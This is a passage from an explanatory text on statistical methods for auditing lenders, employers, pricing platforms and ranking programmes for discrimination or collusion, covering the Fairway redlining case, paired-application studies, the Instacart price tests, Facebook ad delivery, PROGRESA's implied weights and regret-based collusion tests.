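The branches and mailings are good evidence of how the shortfall arose, but weaker evidence that it was intentional, since a company that follows its existing customers might choose the same places. The emails quoted in the complaint show contempt for the areas, but they came from loan officers, a processor and a closer, while local leadership chose the office locations. The monitoring suggests that Fairway's managers should have known about the shortfall, but it doesn't show that they wanted it.

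Fairway (2024) denied discriminating and called the comparison a "quota analysis". It said it took more applications and made more loans in majority-Black tracts than any other non-bank lender with a physical presence in the area. That could be true of a large lender that was avoiding those tracts, because the counts grow with the size of the business. Fairway's comparison also depends on its choice of peers, which excludes banks and lenders without a local office.

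But the agencies' measure has a weakness too, because it can rise without any more applications from majority-Black tracts. If Fairway had turned away half its customers in other areas, its share from those tracts would have risen from 3.7% to about 7%. National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB, DOJ Flag Fairway Independent For Redlining* reports a related complaint from industry lawyers that such comparisons push lenders towards lending by race. The agencies argued that the peers' applications proved there was demand and that Fairway had no legitimate reason for attracting so little of it.

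Fairway also objected that the agencies ignored residents of majority-Black tracts who bought homes elsewhere. The agencies counted applications by the location of the property, so a Black family that used a Fairway loan to move to the suburbs would not have counted in Fairway's favour. This objection is fairer against a claim that Fairway avoided Black customers than against a claim that it avoided Black neighbourhoods. An auditor could test the first claim by comparing the Black share of all Fairway's applicants with the share at its peers.

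No court ruled on these arguments, because Fairway settled. According to the CFPB's case summary, *Fairway Independent Mortgage Corporation*, the order required Fairway to pay a $1.9 million penalty, provide $7 million in loan subsidies and open an office in a majority-Black neighbourhood. The complaint relied partly on a rule against discouraging applicants, and the CFPB narrowed that rule in 2026.

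Agencies can also change their minds about a case. In 2025 the CFPB tried to undo its settlement with another lender, Townstone, because it no longer believed the case had a legal or factual basis, but the court refused (Mortgage Professional America, *Court denies CFPB, Townstone attempt to undo redlining settlement*). That year, the Justice Department also ended several other redlining orders early. *More early terminations of redlining consent orders* (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2025) reports that the department ended one of them because the bank had complied. The bank's compliance doesn't show whether the original evidence was sound.

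### How peers and boundaries change the result

Suppose that a metropolitan area consists of a city and its suburbs, and that Eastside, in the city, contains all of its majority-Black tracts. Every lender receives 20% of its city applications from Eastside, so none is avoiding the district within the city. The lenders differ only in how much of their business is in the suburbs:

| | City applications | From Eastside | Suburban applications | Eastside share of total |
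|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited lender | 200 | 40 | 800 | 4% |
| City peer | 1,600 | 320 | 400 | 16% |
| Suburban peer | 400 | 80 | 1,600 | 4% |

The two peers together receive 10% of their applications from Eastside. The audited lender receives 4%, which is 60 applications short of that rate. It is 120 short when compared with the city peer alone, and has no shortfall when compared with the suburban peer. The shortfall also disappears if the auditor draws the boundary around the city, because all three lenders then have a 20% share. A significance test doesn't help the auditor choose between these answers, because it takes the peers and the boundary as given. If the lender and its two peers had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap as large as 4% against 10% only about twice in a billion audits.

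The narrower boundary isn't always fairer. If the lender put its offices in the suburbs to avoid Eastside, comparing lenders only within the city would hide that. *Putting Together an Action Plan to Minimize Redlining Risk*, advice to lenders from the consultancy Treliant, calls the choice of peers "as much of an art as it is a science". An auditor should therefore choose the peers and boundary before seeing the results, then report how the answer changes under other reasonable choices.

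The same arithmetic applies to the Fairway case. Suppose that majority-Black tracts supplied the same proportion of Jefferson County applications for Fairway as for its peers. Fairway's overall shortfall would then mean that Jefferson's share of Fairway's applications was only 30% of its share of the peers' applications. Jefferson has just over 60% of the area's population. If it supplied 60% of the peers' applications, it would have had to supply about 18% of Fairway's. An auditor could check these shares in the HMDA data.

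In majority-Black tracts, 41.4% of Fairway's applicants were Black, compared with 76.7% of its peers' applicants. A suburban customer base would not by itself explain this gap, because the comparison excludes the suburbs. Part of the gap could come from differences in where the lenders' applicants lived within these tracts. Only about 14% of Fairway's applications from majority-Black tracts came from tracts that were more than 80% Black, compared with 37% of its peers'. Comparing lenders tract by tract would show how much of the gap remains.

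The definition of a minority area can also change the result. In a case against Trident, a Philadelphia lender, the agencies included areas where Asian and Native American residents helped make up the majority. National Law Review's *First DOJ Settlement With Nonbank Lender Exemplifies the DOJ’s Commitment* notes that the Justice Department's other settlements in the preceding year had considered only majority-Black and Hispanic areas.

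No fixed share of applications from majority-Black or Hispanic areas determines whether a lender is redlining. WBK's *Mortgage Lender Agrees to Pay DOJ $1.75 Million* describes a Miami case in which 30.4% of the lender's applications came from such areas, but the Justice Department still accused it of falling well behind its peers.

### Models that choose whom to contact

A model can avoid a district in the same way if it selects who receives an offer. Under the FDIC procedures, examiners already have to find out how a lender selects people for pre-approved offers and how its telemarketing systems select people to call. Suppose a model scores 100,000 homeowners, 30,000 of them in Eastside, and sends offers to 20,000. If the log contains only the offers, the auditor sees 2,000 Eastside addresses and 18,000 others. With the full list of scored homeowners, the auditor can calculate that offers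 went to 6.7% of those in Eastside and 25.7% of the rest.

The auditor therefore needs records of the eligible population, including the people the model passed over. For a car insurer, these records might cover every registered vehicle in the area. Census totals are enough to compare rates between districts, as the 1989 Boston study did, but individual records let the auditor treat "not contacted" as a decision and compare similar people. For online advertising, the auditor also needs to know whom the operator tried to reach, because the platform's delivery system can skew the audience on its own.

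Even the full list may not be enough to identify the objective. If each offer costs 1 and each reply brings in 50, contacting someone is worthwhile only if they have at least a 2% chance of replying. Eastside homeowners might have a 1.5% chance because few of them have heard of the lender. A model with no hidden penalty would skip them, and the lender would remain unfamiliar to them. A model with a hidden penalty might skip the same people even if they were likely to reply. Records of offers sent to a random sample of homeowners would help distinguish the two models. If Eastside recipients replied as often as the people the model usually contacts, and their replies were worth as much to the lender, a low reply rate could not explain why the model left them out.

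## Paired tests and coordinated shoppers

Only the lender can send offers to homeowners chosen at random, which would help show why a model passes over Eastside. An auditor can run a smaller experiment without the lender's help by applying for loans. In a paired test, the auditor submits two matched applications that differ in one trait and compares the decisions. The auditor still can't see inside the model, but each application produces a decision record whose inputs the auditor chose.

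To test the lender with the hidden penalty, the auditor would invent two applicants with the same income, debts and payment history, but give only one of them an Eastside address. If the lender puts p at 0.85, it refuses the Eastside applicant and approves the other. At 0.95 it approves both, and at 0.7 it refuses both. If all the invented applicants have excellent finances, the auditor will miss the penalty, so the pairs should cover a range of qualifications.

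### Why randomising one trait works

The mortgage regressions suffered from omitted-variable bias when a missing factor was more common in one group. An auditor who writes the applications and tosses a coin to decide which one in each pair gets the Eastside address removes such differences on average, whatever the factor, and so doesn't need a list of the lender's inputs or a theory of which controls are legitimate. The two sets of applications can still differ by chance, but less so as the number of pairs grows.

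A gap between the pairs shows that the lender's rule depends on the address. It doesn't by itself show whether the cause is a hidden penalty, larger losses on default or underestimated repayment, but an auditor who chooses the inputs can look for cases where these explanations disagree. Suppose every applicant offers a guarantor who would cover the whole loss on a default. Approving an applicant is then worth p, because a default costs the lender nothing. If p is 0.4, a lender that was worried about Eastside losses approves, and so does one that underestimates p by 0.1. The lender with the penalty of 0.5 still refuses in Eastside, because 0.4 − 0.5 is negative, and approves elsewhere. Nobody could separate these lenders from a log that contained no guaranteed loans. (A real lender would want to check the guarantor, which is one reason why this test is easier to describe than to run.)

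### Testers in person and on paper

Economists call the in-person version of a paired test an audit study and the written version a correspondence study. In housing audits, testers of different races ask about the same homes for rent or sale, and in lending audits they visit a bank.

In 2023 the CFPB and the Justice Department sent testers posing as well-qualified Black and white small-business owners to 50 bank branches in Virginia and New York (CFPB, *Matched-Pair Testing in Small Business Lending Markets*). Each Black tester had a slightly better financial profile than the matched white tester, according to Consumer Finance Monitor, so the profiles could not explain worse treatment. Lenders expressed interest in an application from 40% of the white testers and 23% of the Black testers. They also steered Black testers more often towards other products, such as business credit cards (Consumer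 Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB releases study on differential treatment of Black and white small business*, 2024). The 50 pairs of visits covered 23 institutions, or about two pairs each, which is far too few to accuse any one bank. The CFPB warned against applying the findings to specific institutions.

In-person tests have two weaknesses. No two people are identical, and testers usually know what the test is for. In *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, Neumark describes how the economists Heckman and Siegelman in 1993 criticised tests by the Urban Institute, a research organisation. The institute had told testers during training about "the pervasive problem of discrimination in the United States", which could have led them to behave in ways that produced the expected result.

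Written applications avoid this problem. In the best-known study, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent four invented résumés to each of 1,112 job openings in Boston and Chicago, two with distinctively Black names and two with distinctively white ones. Employers called back 6.3% of the applicants with Black names and 9.4% of those with white names. Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, count more than 80 field experiments in 23 countries since 2000, nearly all of which found discrimination against minorities.

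### Heckman and Siegelman's objection

Heckman and Siegelman also raised a deeper objection that applies even if the résumés are perfectly matched and employers believe the groups are equal on average. Employers care about qualities that a résumé doesn't show. If those qualities vary more in one group than in the other, callback rates can differ even when employers don't penalize either group, and can be equal even when they do.

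Suppose an employer calls back applicants whose productivity seems likely to exceed a standard. Let m be how far the résumé is above or below that standard, σ the spread of the unseen qualities in each group, and γ any penalty for being Black (zero or negative). If the unseen qualities follow a bell curve, the callback rates are

white: Φ(m/σ_W)  Black: Φ((m + γ)/σ_B),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Some invented values show what can go wrong:

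| Case | m | σ_W | σ_B | γ | White callbacks | Black callbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak résumés, no penalty | −1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 15.9% | 10.6% |
| Strong résumés, no penalty | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 84.1% | 89.4% |
| Weak résumés, penalty | −1 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.25 | 15.9% | 15.9% |

A weak applicant needs unusually good unseen qualities to reach the standard, which are more common in the group with the wider spread. A strong applicant only has to avoid unusually bad ones, which favours the group with the narrower spread. The first two employers apply no penalty, yet one appears to discriminate against Black applicants and the other against white applicants. The third applies a penalty that the test misses completely.

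Neumark's correction uses résumés of varying quality. If a better qualification adds the same amount to perceived productivity in both groups, any difference in how strongly callbacks respond to it must come from the spreads. If every résumé sent to the first employer improves by 0.5, white callbacks rise from 15.9% to 30.9%, which moves the number inside Φ from −1 to −0.5. Black callbacks rise from 10.6% to 26.6%, which moves it from −1.25 to −0.625. The number moves by 0.5 for white applicants and 0.625 for Black applicants, so the Black spread is 0.5/0.625 = 0.8 times the white one. Multiplying −1.25 by 0.8 gives −1, the same as for white applicants, so γ is zero.

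The correction assumes that the bell curve applies and that a qualification counts equally for both groups. An employer who discounts a degree when a Black applicant holds it would violate the second assumption. With several qualifications, the auditor can partly check that assumption, because if it holds, each qualification should imply the same ratio of spreads.

Neumark and Rich found ten earlier studies with enough variation in qualifications to apply the correction. Four were about rental housing, where minority applicants had been 9 to 17 percentage points less likely to get a positive response, and those results held up after the correction. In the six labour-market studies, just over half of the estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Losing significance is weak evidence that there was no discrimination, because the correction estimates more quantities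 from the same data. Still, the labour-market evidence is less uniform than it appeared in the original studies.

For an auditor, the objection casts more doubt on inferences about the objective than on inferences about the decision rule. If an employer treats two equivalent résumés differently because of the names on them, the name is affecting the decision, whether the employer dislikes Black applicants or has beliefs about how much they vary. But the uncorrected gap can't establish γ, the penalty itself.

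### From averages to accusing one employer

A regulator can't tell from an average gap across a thousand employers which of them to investigate, and the evidence on any single employer is thin. Suppose two white and two Black applicants apply to one employer, and it calls back only the two white applicants. An employer that ignored race and called back two of the four would choose the same two one time in six, so the result is far from statistically significant.

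Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, strengthen this evidence with data on the other employers in the experiment. They assume that each job has a callback probability for white applicants and one for Black applicants, and they treat any difference between the two as discrimination. They use data from thousands of jobs to learn a good deal about how these probabilities are distributed, then apply Bayes' rule to combine that distribution with the callbacks from one job.

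An earlier version, *Audits as Evidence* (Kline and Walters, 2019), works through an example with the Boston and Chicago data. In 34 of every 100 jobs where employers called back exactly two applicants, they called the two white ones. If no employer had used race, the figure would have been about 17. From such departures, Kline and Walters estimate that employers ignored race in at most 56 of the 100 jobs. In one-sixth of those, about nine, employers would have called both white applicants by chance. Employers therefore ignored race in at most nine of the 34 jobs, or 27%, where they called only the two white applicants.

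Kline and Walters's main results come from a later experiment by Nunley and colleagues (2015), who applied to 2,305 openings for recent graduates. Applications with white names got callbacks 18.0% of the time, and those with Black names 15.4%. Kline and Walters estimate that this modest gap came from about 17% of the jobs, where a white applicant's odds of a callback were roughly 50 times as high as a Black applicant's. They also estimate that at least 85% of the jobs where both white applicants and neither Black applicant got a callback involved discrimination against Black applicants.

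The 85% lower bound is less certain than "at least" suggests. It comes from a method that allows callback probabilities to follow almost any distribution. The simpler model behind the 17% figure, which divides jobs into those where employers discriminate and those where they don't, gives 62% for the same pattern. That model also fits the observed callbacks to within sampling error, so the 85% bound probably has a wide margin of error.

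Kline and Walters then use the simpler model to estimate how well a regulator could detect discrimination with ten applications per job, accusing only jobs at least 80% likely to be discriminating. With five matched pairs, the regulator would catch about 7.5% of the discriminating jobs. Giving the Black applicants the stronger résumés raises this to almost 10%, because a callback for a weak white applicant over a strong Black one is more suspicious. In both designs, the regulator would falsely accuse fewer than 0.2% of the other jobs.

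At these rates, employers discriminate in 170 of every 1,000 jobs. The regulator catches between 12 and 17 of these and makes fewer than two false accusations among the other 830. At least 88% of its accusations are therefore correct at the lower catch rate, and at least 91% at the higher one, though the share would fall in a market with less discrimination. In exchange for this accuracy, the regulator misses more than 150 of the jobs where employers discriminate. The usual alternative is to accuse every employer whose job fails a significance test at the 1% level. With only four applications per job, this would produce more accusations, but Kline and Walters find that most of them would be wrong.

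The calculation assumes that the regulator knows how discrimination is distributed across the market. Kline and Walters check what happens if it knows only what the earlier experiment could establish. A cautious regulator would then raise its threshold from 80% to 83% and investigate slightly fewer jobs. Kline and Walters also assume that employers judge each application independently. That assumption would fail if a recruiter stopped reading after finding two good candidates. Their tests found no sign of this with up to eight applications per job, but nobody had tried ten.

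Looking at individual jobs can also reveal discrimination that doesn't show up in an average. In an experiment in Mexico City, women's callback rate was 3.3 percentage points higher than men's. Kline and Walters estimate that at least 14% of the jobs discriminated against men and at least 6% against women, so the two partly cancelled out in the average.

A hiring model should be easier to catch discriminating by name than a human recruiter, because it is more consistent. If it scores applications by a fixed rule, a single pair that differs only in the name but gets different scores proves that the name matters. But the auditor sees only whether each applicant gets a call, which may also depend on a recruiter's choice or on whether the vacancy has been filled.

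Testing the same firm many times also strengthens the evidence. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) draws on about 84,000 applications to 108 large US companies. The study aimed to sample 125 entry-level vacancies per firm, each in a different county, and to send four pairs of applications to each vacancy. Applicants with distinctively Black names received 7% fewer contacts, and the fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost contacts.

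Kline and colleagues gave 97 of the firms one of four grades, using a rule that ranks one firm below another only with at least 80% confidence. The five firms with the worst grade contacted white applicants about 22% more often than Black applicants, while the 11 with the best grade had very small gaps. The researchers expect about 5% of pairs of firms to be in the wrong order.

These grades use each firm's industry as evidence, since industry accounts for about half of the variation between firms. Without it, the method produces only three grades, and two firms rather than five receive the worst grade. Using industry makes the ranking more accurate overall, but a firm in an industry with large gaps can receive a worse grade than its own record justifies. That seems acceptable for deciding which firms to investigate, but less acceptable for proving a case against a particular firm.

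### The Instacart shoppers

Auditors can test prices in a similar way by having many people shop for the same goods at once. In September 2025 three US organisations, Groundwork Collaborative, Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union, did this on Instacart, a grocery-delivery platform. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes five tests with 437 volunteers at two Target and three Safeway stores. In each test, the volunteers added the same 18 to 20 items from one store to their carts at the same time, took screenshots of the prices and left without buying. Many submissions were incomplete or showed the wrong product, so the analysis covers 193.

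About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. For those items, the highest price averaged 13% above the lowest, and the largest gaps were 23%. At a Safeway in Washington, D.C., a dozen eggs had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. Basket totals varied by about 7% on average.

These tests are strong evidence that Instacart offered different people different prices for the same goods, because their design ruled out the usual explanations. Everyone shopped from the same store at the same time, and the researchers excluded delivery charges. In one test, 14 of the analysed participants shopped from the same conference room, and the results were similar to those of the other tests, so the shoppers' locations probably didn't cause the price differences.

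The design gave much weaker evidence about why the prices differed. The organisers held the basket constant but didn't randomise any shopper trait, so they had to use regression to look for personalised pricing. They compared prices by age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart, and found only small differences that were not statistically significant.

How reassuring this is depends on the test's power. At the Target in North Canton, Ohio, the reported basket totals have a standard deviation of about 2.5%. If that was typical, comparing two equal halves of the 193 shoppers would have had 80% power to detect a price difference of about 1%. A surcharge on one shopper in ten would have to be about 1.7% to be detected with the same power. The result is therefore fairly good evidence against a large surcharge on women, for example, but weak evidence against one based on traits that nobody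 recorded, such as shopping history in the Safeway tests.

Instacart said it assigned customers to price tests at random and used no personal or demographic data. It also said that the tests were short-term, ten retail partners used them, and most customers saw the standard price. Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025) reports that the company had offered the testing service to retailers since 2023 to help them learn what customers would pay.

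Gardner and Gedye (2026), two of the investigators, dispute parts of this account in *Same Cart Different Price*, a presentation to a UN working group. They contrast the claim about the standard price with their finding that 92% of shoppers saw a total above the lowest one. That figure comes from one Safeway in Seattle, and it doesn't contradict the company, because the standard price need not be the lowest. In the same store, 62% of shoppers saw the highest price for a box of crackers, and that price could well have been the standard one.

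Gardner and Gedye also point out that patents held by Instacart and Eversight, the pricing-software company Instacart bought in 2022, describe using purchase histories, age, gender and income. Instacart replied that patents use broad language to keep options open. The patents are good evidence that the company had considered personalised pricing, but not that it used personal data in these tests.

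At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly all the shoppers fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. Instacart said it assigned customers "by product category and location". If it had made a separate random draw for each of many categories, a few dozen shoppers would have ended up with far more than seven combinations of prices, so each assignment probably covered much of the basket. A single random draw per shopper would produce the same pattern, but so would a rule that sorted shoppers by what Instacart knew about them.

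Some of the variation was in the advertised discount rather than the price. Every shopper at the Seattle store could buy a box of saltines for $3.99, but the crossed-out "original" price was $5.93, $5.99 or $6.69, depending on the shopper. Consumer Reports (2025) asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, to investigate whether such original prices were genuine. Since everyone would have paid the same, a natural explanation is that someone was testing how shoppers respond to a bigger apparent discount. Instacart's denial is also narrower for discounts, because the company said that brands advertising on the platform may use behavioural data to choose them.

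Random assignment would not show what the results were for. Instacart's chief executive said in 2024 that its pricing algorithms help to find the categories in which customers are more sensitive to price, and to set prices accordingly. A retailer could use the results to raise everyone's price for goods that people buy anyway, or to work out which customers would pay more, and the screenshots would look the same in both cases.

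The harm the tests did also depends on their purpose. Groundwork Collaborative calculates that a 7% difference could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. The family would pay that much extra only if it were in an expensive group every time. If Instacart drew new groups at random for each short test, cheap and expensive baskets would largely cancel out over a year.

A better test of personalised pricing would randomise the shoppers' purchase histories. The auditor could open new accounts, randomly assign each to buy either premium brands or the cheapest ones for a month, and then compare the prices they are shown for the same basket. A gap between the two sets of accounts would show that purchase history affects the price. Repeating the original test with the same people would also help. If shoppers are randomly regrouped each week, a shopper's group one week should not predict their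 group the next.

An auditor can no longer do this for item prices because Instacart ended all tests of them in December 2025, about two weeks after the investigation came out. The company continued to deny that it had used personal data. According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, Instacart still lets retailers and brands test promotions and discounts, so an auditor could try the method on those.

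The FTC has since taken up the question of purpose, and it can demand answers from the company. In October 2026 it ordered Instacart and eight other companies to document the inputs and tools they use to set prices (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). The orders are part of a market study and do not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. Two months earlier, the FTC had proposed a policy on undisclosed personalised pricing. According to a House Oversight Committee letter (2026), using personal data to set a price without clear disclosure may be unfair or deceptive where customers expect the price not to depend on that data.

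### Paired advertisements

Auditors have also used matched cases to investigate what an advertising platform optimises for. An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Facebook's delivery system decides who in that audience sees the advertisement. In *Discrimination through Optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) bought advertisements for different jobs with the same target audience. In the most extreme cases, men made up 90% of the people who saw advertisements for lumber jobs, and women made up 85% of those who saw advertisements for supermarket cashier jobs.

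Viewers' reactions might have caused some of this, for example if men clicked on the lumber advertisements and the system then showed those advertisements to more men. Ali and colleagues separated the system's predictions from these reactions by making some images almost transparent, so that people saw a blank space but software could still read the picture. Images aimed at men and images aimed at women still reached different audiences, so the system must have been responding to the image content.

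A platform could defend a gender skew in who sees its job advertisements by saying that it shows them to qualified people, who for some jobs are mostly men. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this defence with pairs of advertisements. Each pair advertised the same kind of job, with similar requirements, at two companies whose workforces had different proportions of men and women. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where more drivers are women. The researchers ran both advertisements at the same time, with the same audience and budget, so competition from other advertisers and differences in who was online should have affected both about equally.

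If a platform selects people only by their qualifications, two advertisements for jobs requiring similar qualifications should reach a similar mix of men and women. On Facebook they didn't, and the differences followed the gender balance of the existing workforces. Imana and colleagues found no such skew on LinkedIn, although the test could have been too small to detect one.

The pairs are good evidence that Facebook's system wasn't matching people to jobs by qualification alone. They fit a system that predicts who will respond, since men may be more likely to click on a Domino's advertisement, but they also fit one that had learned from past data who tends to work where. Telling these apart would require the system's predictions or its training target, which an advertiser can't see.

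### Where paired tests stop

Paired tests cover only the stages open to the public. A résumé study measures callbacks, but an employer might treat everyone alike at that point and discriminate when it makes offers or sets pay. The bank testers measured encouragement to apply, not approvals or interest rates. Applying for a real loan usually involves a credit check, which an invented person can't pass. Records from real customers or workers, such as Uber drivers' pay histories, can cover the later stages, but the trait being tested isn't randomised in them.

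Fictitious applicants can't repay or default on loans, so a paired test can't be combined with an outcome test on the same cases. If the lender refuses the Eastside applicant in each pair, the auditor knows that the address mattered, but not whether real Eastside borrowers with those finances default more often or cost the lender more when they do.

Invented applicants may also differ from the real ones. An auditor could find a ten-point gap among test applicants near the cut-off at a lender where few real applicants are near it, and would need the lender's own records to estimate how many people the rule affects. Many tests also yield nothing. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, more than 90% of applications got no callback, and when an employer calls nobody, the auditor has no direct evidence of whether it would have treated the applicants differently.

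## Estimating what the decisions maximise

Auditors use regressions, outcome tests and paired tests to check whether one factor, such as race or an address, affects a decision. They can instead estimate a whole objective by writing it as a formula with some unknown numbers and estimating those numbers from the decisions. Because many objectives fit any decision log, the auditor has to choose the general form of the formula beforehand. Researchers have used this method on programmes that rank people to decide who gets help and on sellers whose algorithms set prices.

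### Weights implied by a ranking

A programme that can't help everyone at once might put a group first because its members gain more, or because the programme gives their gains more weight. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) shows how to separate these explanations. In the simplest version of its model, the value of serving someone is that person's benefit multiplied by a weight, w, and the programme serves people from highest value to lowest.

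Suppose a programme gives grants to four people. The auditor sets the weight for valley residents at 1 and wants to find the weight w for hill residents.

| Order served | Person | Area | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Hills | 12 | 12w |
| 2 | Carla | Valley | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | Ben | Hills | 10 | 10w |
| 4 | David | Valley | 4 | 4 |

Ana comes before Carla, so 12w is at least 8 and w is at least 0.67. Carla comes before Ben, so 10w is at most 8 and w is at most 0.8. With equal weights, Ben would have come before Carla. The programme therefore weights hill residents' gains at no more than 80% of the same gains in the valley, even though it serves hill residents earlier on average.

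This works only because Ana and Ben share a weight. If each person could have a separate weight, any order would fit. The auditor therefore needs what economists call an exclusion restriction, which here means a characteristic that affects how much people benefit but not the weight the programme gives them.

The full model allows for several outcomes, such as health and schooling:

value = w(x) × (b₁Δv₁ + b₂Δv₂ + … + a) + error.

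Each Δv is the programme's effect on one outcome for that person, and each b is the value the programme places on that outcome. The constant a is the value of serving someone whatever the measured effects, and x is the set of characteristics that may change the weight. The estimation has four steps:

1. Estimate each Δv, ideally from a randomised trial, and let it vary with people's characteristics.
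2. Choose x, leaving out at least one characteristic that predicts benefit in step 1.
3. Fix a at 1 to set the scale, then find the weights w and values b that make the observed ranking most likely. If V is a person's value without the error, the model puts the chance that person i ranks above everyone below them at exp(Vᵢ) / Σ exp(Vₖ), where the sum covers i and everyone ranked lower.
4. Repeat the whole procedure on randomly reweighted data, so that the confidence intervals reflect errors in the benefits as well as in the weights.

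The same procedure works if the log contains only yes-or-no decisions, but the estimates are usually less precise.

### Mexico's PROGRESA programme

Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, a program that began paying cash to poor Mexican households in 1997. The payments averaged 197 pesos a month (about $20 at the time). The government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998 and made the other 186 wait until 2000. Comparing the two groups shows that the payments raised household consumption by about 16% and reduced children's sick days, but hardly changed school attendance. Consumption rose most among Indigenous households.

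A poverty score set the order of priority within each village. Among the 7,767 households in the analysis, being indigenous raised a household's priority by 0.606 on the model's logarithmic scale, holding income, household size and the age and education of the household's head constant. Despite this apparent favouritism, the implied weight on indigenous households is −0.174 on the same scale once the model accounts for benefits (95% confidence interval −0.225 to −0.042). A gain to an indigenous household therefore counted for about 84% as much as the same gain to a similar non-indigenous one. If the programme had weighted all households equally, being indigenous would have raised priority by 1.987 instead of 0.606.

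The claim that the score favoured indigenous households less than the ranking suggests is better supported than the claim that it disfavoured them. The main estimate, which gives these households a negative weight, measures consumption in logarithms, so the same sum counts for more in a household that consumes less. When Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos instead, the weight became positive, though much smaller relative to the other weights than the ranking alone would suggest. It was also positive when they used only each household's eligibility instead of the full ranking.

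PROGRESA officials first classified households as poor or not by income per person, then built a score that predicted this classification from characteristics such as housing and occupation. Nobody there chose the implied weight of −0.174. The implied weights describe an objective that would produce roughly the same ranking, which need not be the objective anyone had.

Comparing implied values with declared aims can also mislead an auditor. PROGRESA's policy documents emphasised children's health and education as well as poverty, yet in the model, effects on health and schooling account for less than 1% of the programme's value. This small share does not show that the programme had abandoned those two aims, because families partly choose these outcomes themselves. For such outcomes, b measures only how much more weight they carry in the programme's decisions than in the family's, so b for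 schooling would be zero if the two weights were equal. The estimates for health and schooling are also imprecise.

The method can still show whether changing a rule brings it closer to what people want. A revised score from 2003 implies a weight of 0.062 on indigenous households, close to the 0.065 implied by Mexican residents' answers in the researchers' 2023 survey. VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), the researchers' account for a wider audience, suggests that outside groups could run such audits without the policymaker's permission, for example on a proposed vaccine distribution plan. They would still need a trial or other good evidence of who benefits.

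### If the benefits are wrong

The ranking reveals only the product of weight and benefit, so an error in estimating one causes an error in the other. Suppose the auditor of the four grants underestimates the hill residents' benefits by half, at 6 for Ana and 5 for Ben. The same order then implies that w is between 1.33 and 1.6, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the programme favours hill residents when it actually undervalues them. Random errors in the benefits can also bias the estimated weights or push them towards zero, although a statistical correction for this changed the PROGRESA results very little.

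An auditor with accurate benefit figures can still infer the wrong preferences if the programme used inaccurate ones. Suppose the programme valued everyone equally but estimated Ben's gain at 7 instead of 10. It would have served the four people in the same order, and the auditor would infer a bias against the hills. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that implied and actual preferences can differ for this reason. They also warn that a racially biased policy may appear to favour certain incomes if the auditor leaves race out of x.

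The method needs some changes to work for a lender, which wants borrowers who will repay, not those whom a loan would help most. Björkegren and colleagues suggest replacing the benefit with the predicted outcome, which for the example lender is the expected profit, 5p − 4. Multiplying this by a positive weight doesn't change its sign, so w doesn't affect which loans are made if the lender has enough money for every profitable one. To look for the Eastside penalty, the auditor can instead set w to 1 everywhere and let a differ between districts. If a is zero elsewhere, a cut-off of 0.9 in Eastside implies that a is −0.5 there. This is the hidden penalty, but a lender that underestimated Eastside repayment would produce the same estimate.

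### Testing prices for collusion

Sellers who collude keep their prices above the competitive level. In simulations, some pricing algorithms have learned to do this without communicating. This is a problem for US antitrust law, which generally requires evidence of an express agreement. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a test of whether each price was in the seller's own interest, given what rivals were charging. The test requires neither messages between the sellers nor the algorithm's code.

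The test measures calibrated regret, which is how much more the seller would have earned per round by consistently replacing each of its prices with a better one. For example, the auditor takes all the rounds in which the seller charged 0.60 and asks whether another price would have earned more in those same rounds. The auditor then does the same for every other price the seller used. In symbols, the regret over T rounds is

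R = max over σ of (1/T) Σₜ [(σ(pₜ) − c) xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) xₜ(pₜ)].

Here pₜ is the price in round t, c is the cost of supplying one unit, and xₜ(p), which lies between 0 and 1, is the expected number of units sold at price p. The rule σ assigns a replacement price to each price, and the formula uses the best such rule.

An example in the paper has two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer values each seller's product at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys whichever offers more value above its price, or nothing. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Suppose the sellers charge 0.60 and 0.65 instead. The table shows what the seller charging 0.60 could expect to earn per round at four prices while its rival stays at 0.65:

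| Price | Chance of a sale | Earnings if cost is 0.1 | Earnings if cost is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 43.9% | 0.1755 | 0.0878 |
| 0.55 | 38.9% | 0.1749 | 0.0972 |
| 0.60 | 33.9% | 0.1694 | 0.1016 |
| 0.65 | 28.9% | 0.1588 | 0.1011 |

At the true cost of 0.1, the seller's regret is about 0.006 per round, which is what it gives up by charging 0.60 instead of 0.50. A seller acting in its own immediate interest would cut the price, and collusion requires it to keep the price up. Hartline and colleagues therefore treat low regret as the sign of competitive behaviour. Any seller can achieve low regret whatever its rivals do, and if all sellers achieve it, their prices settle into a pattern from which none could gain by deviating alone. Prices may still move together, as hotel prices do when demand is high.

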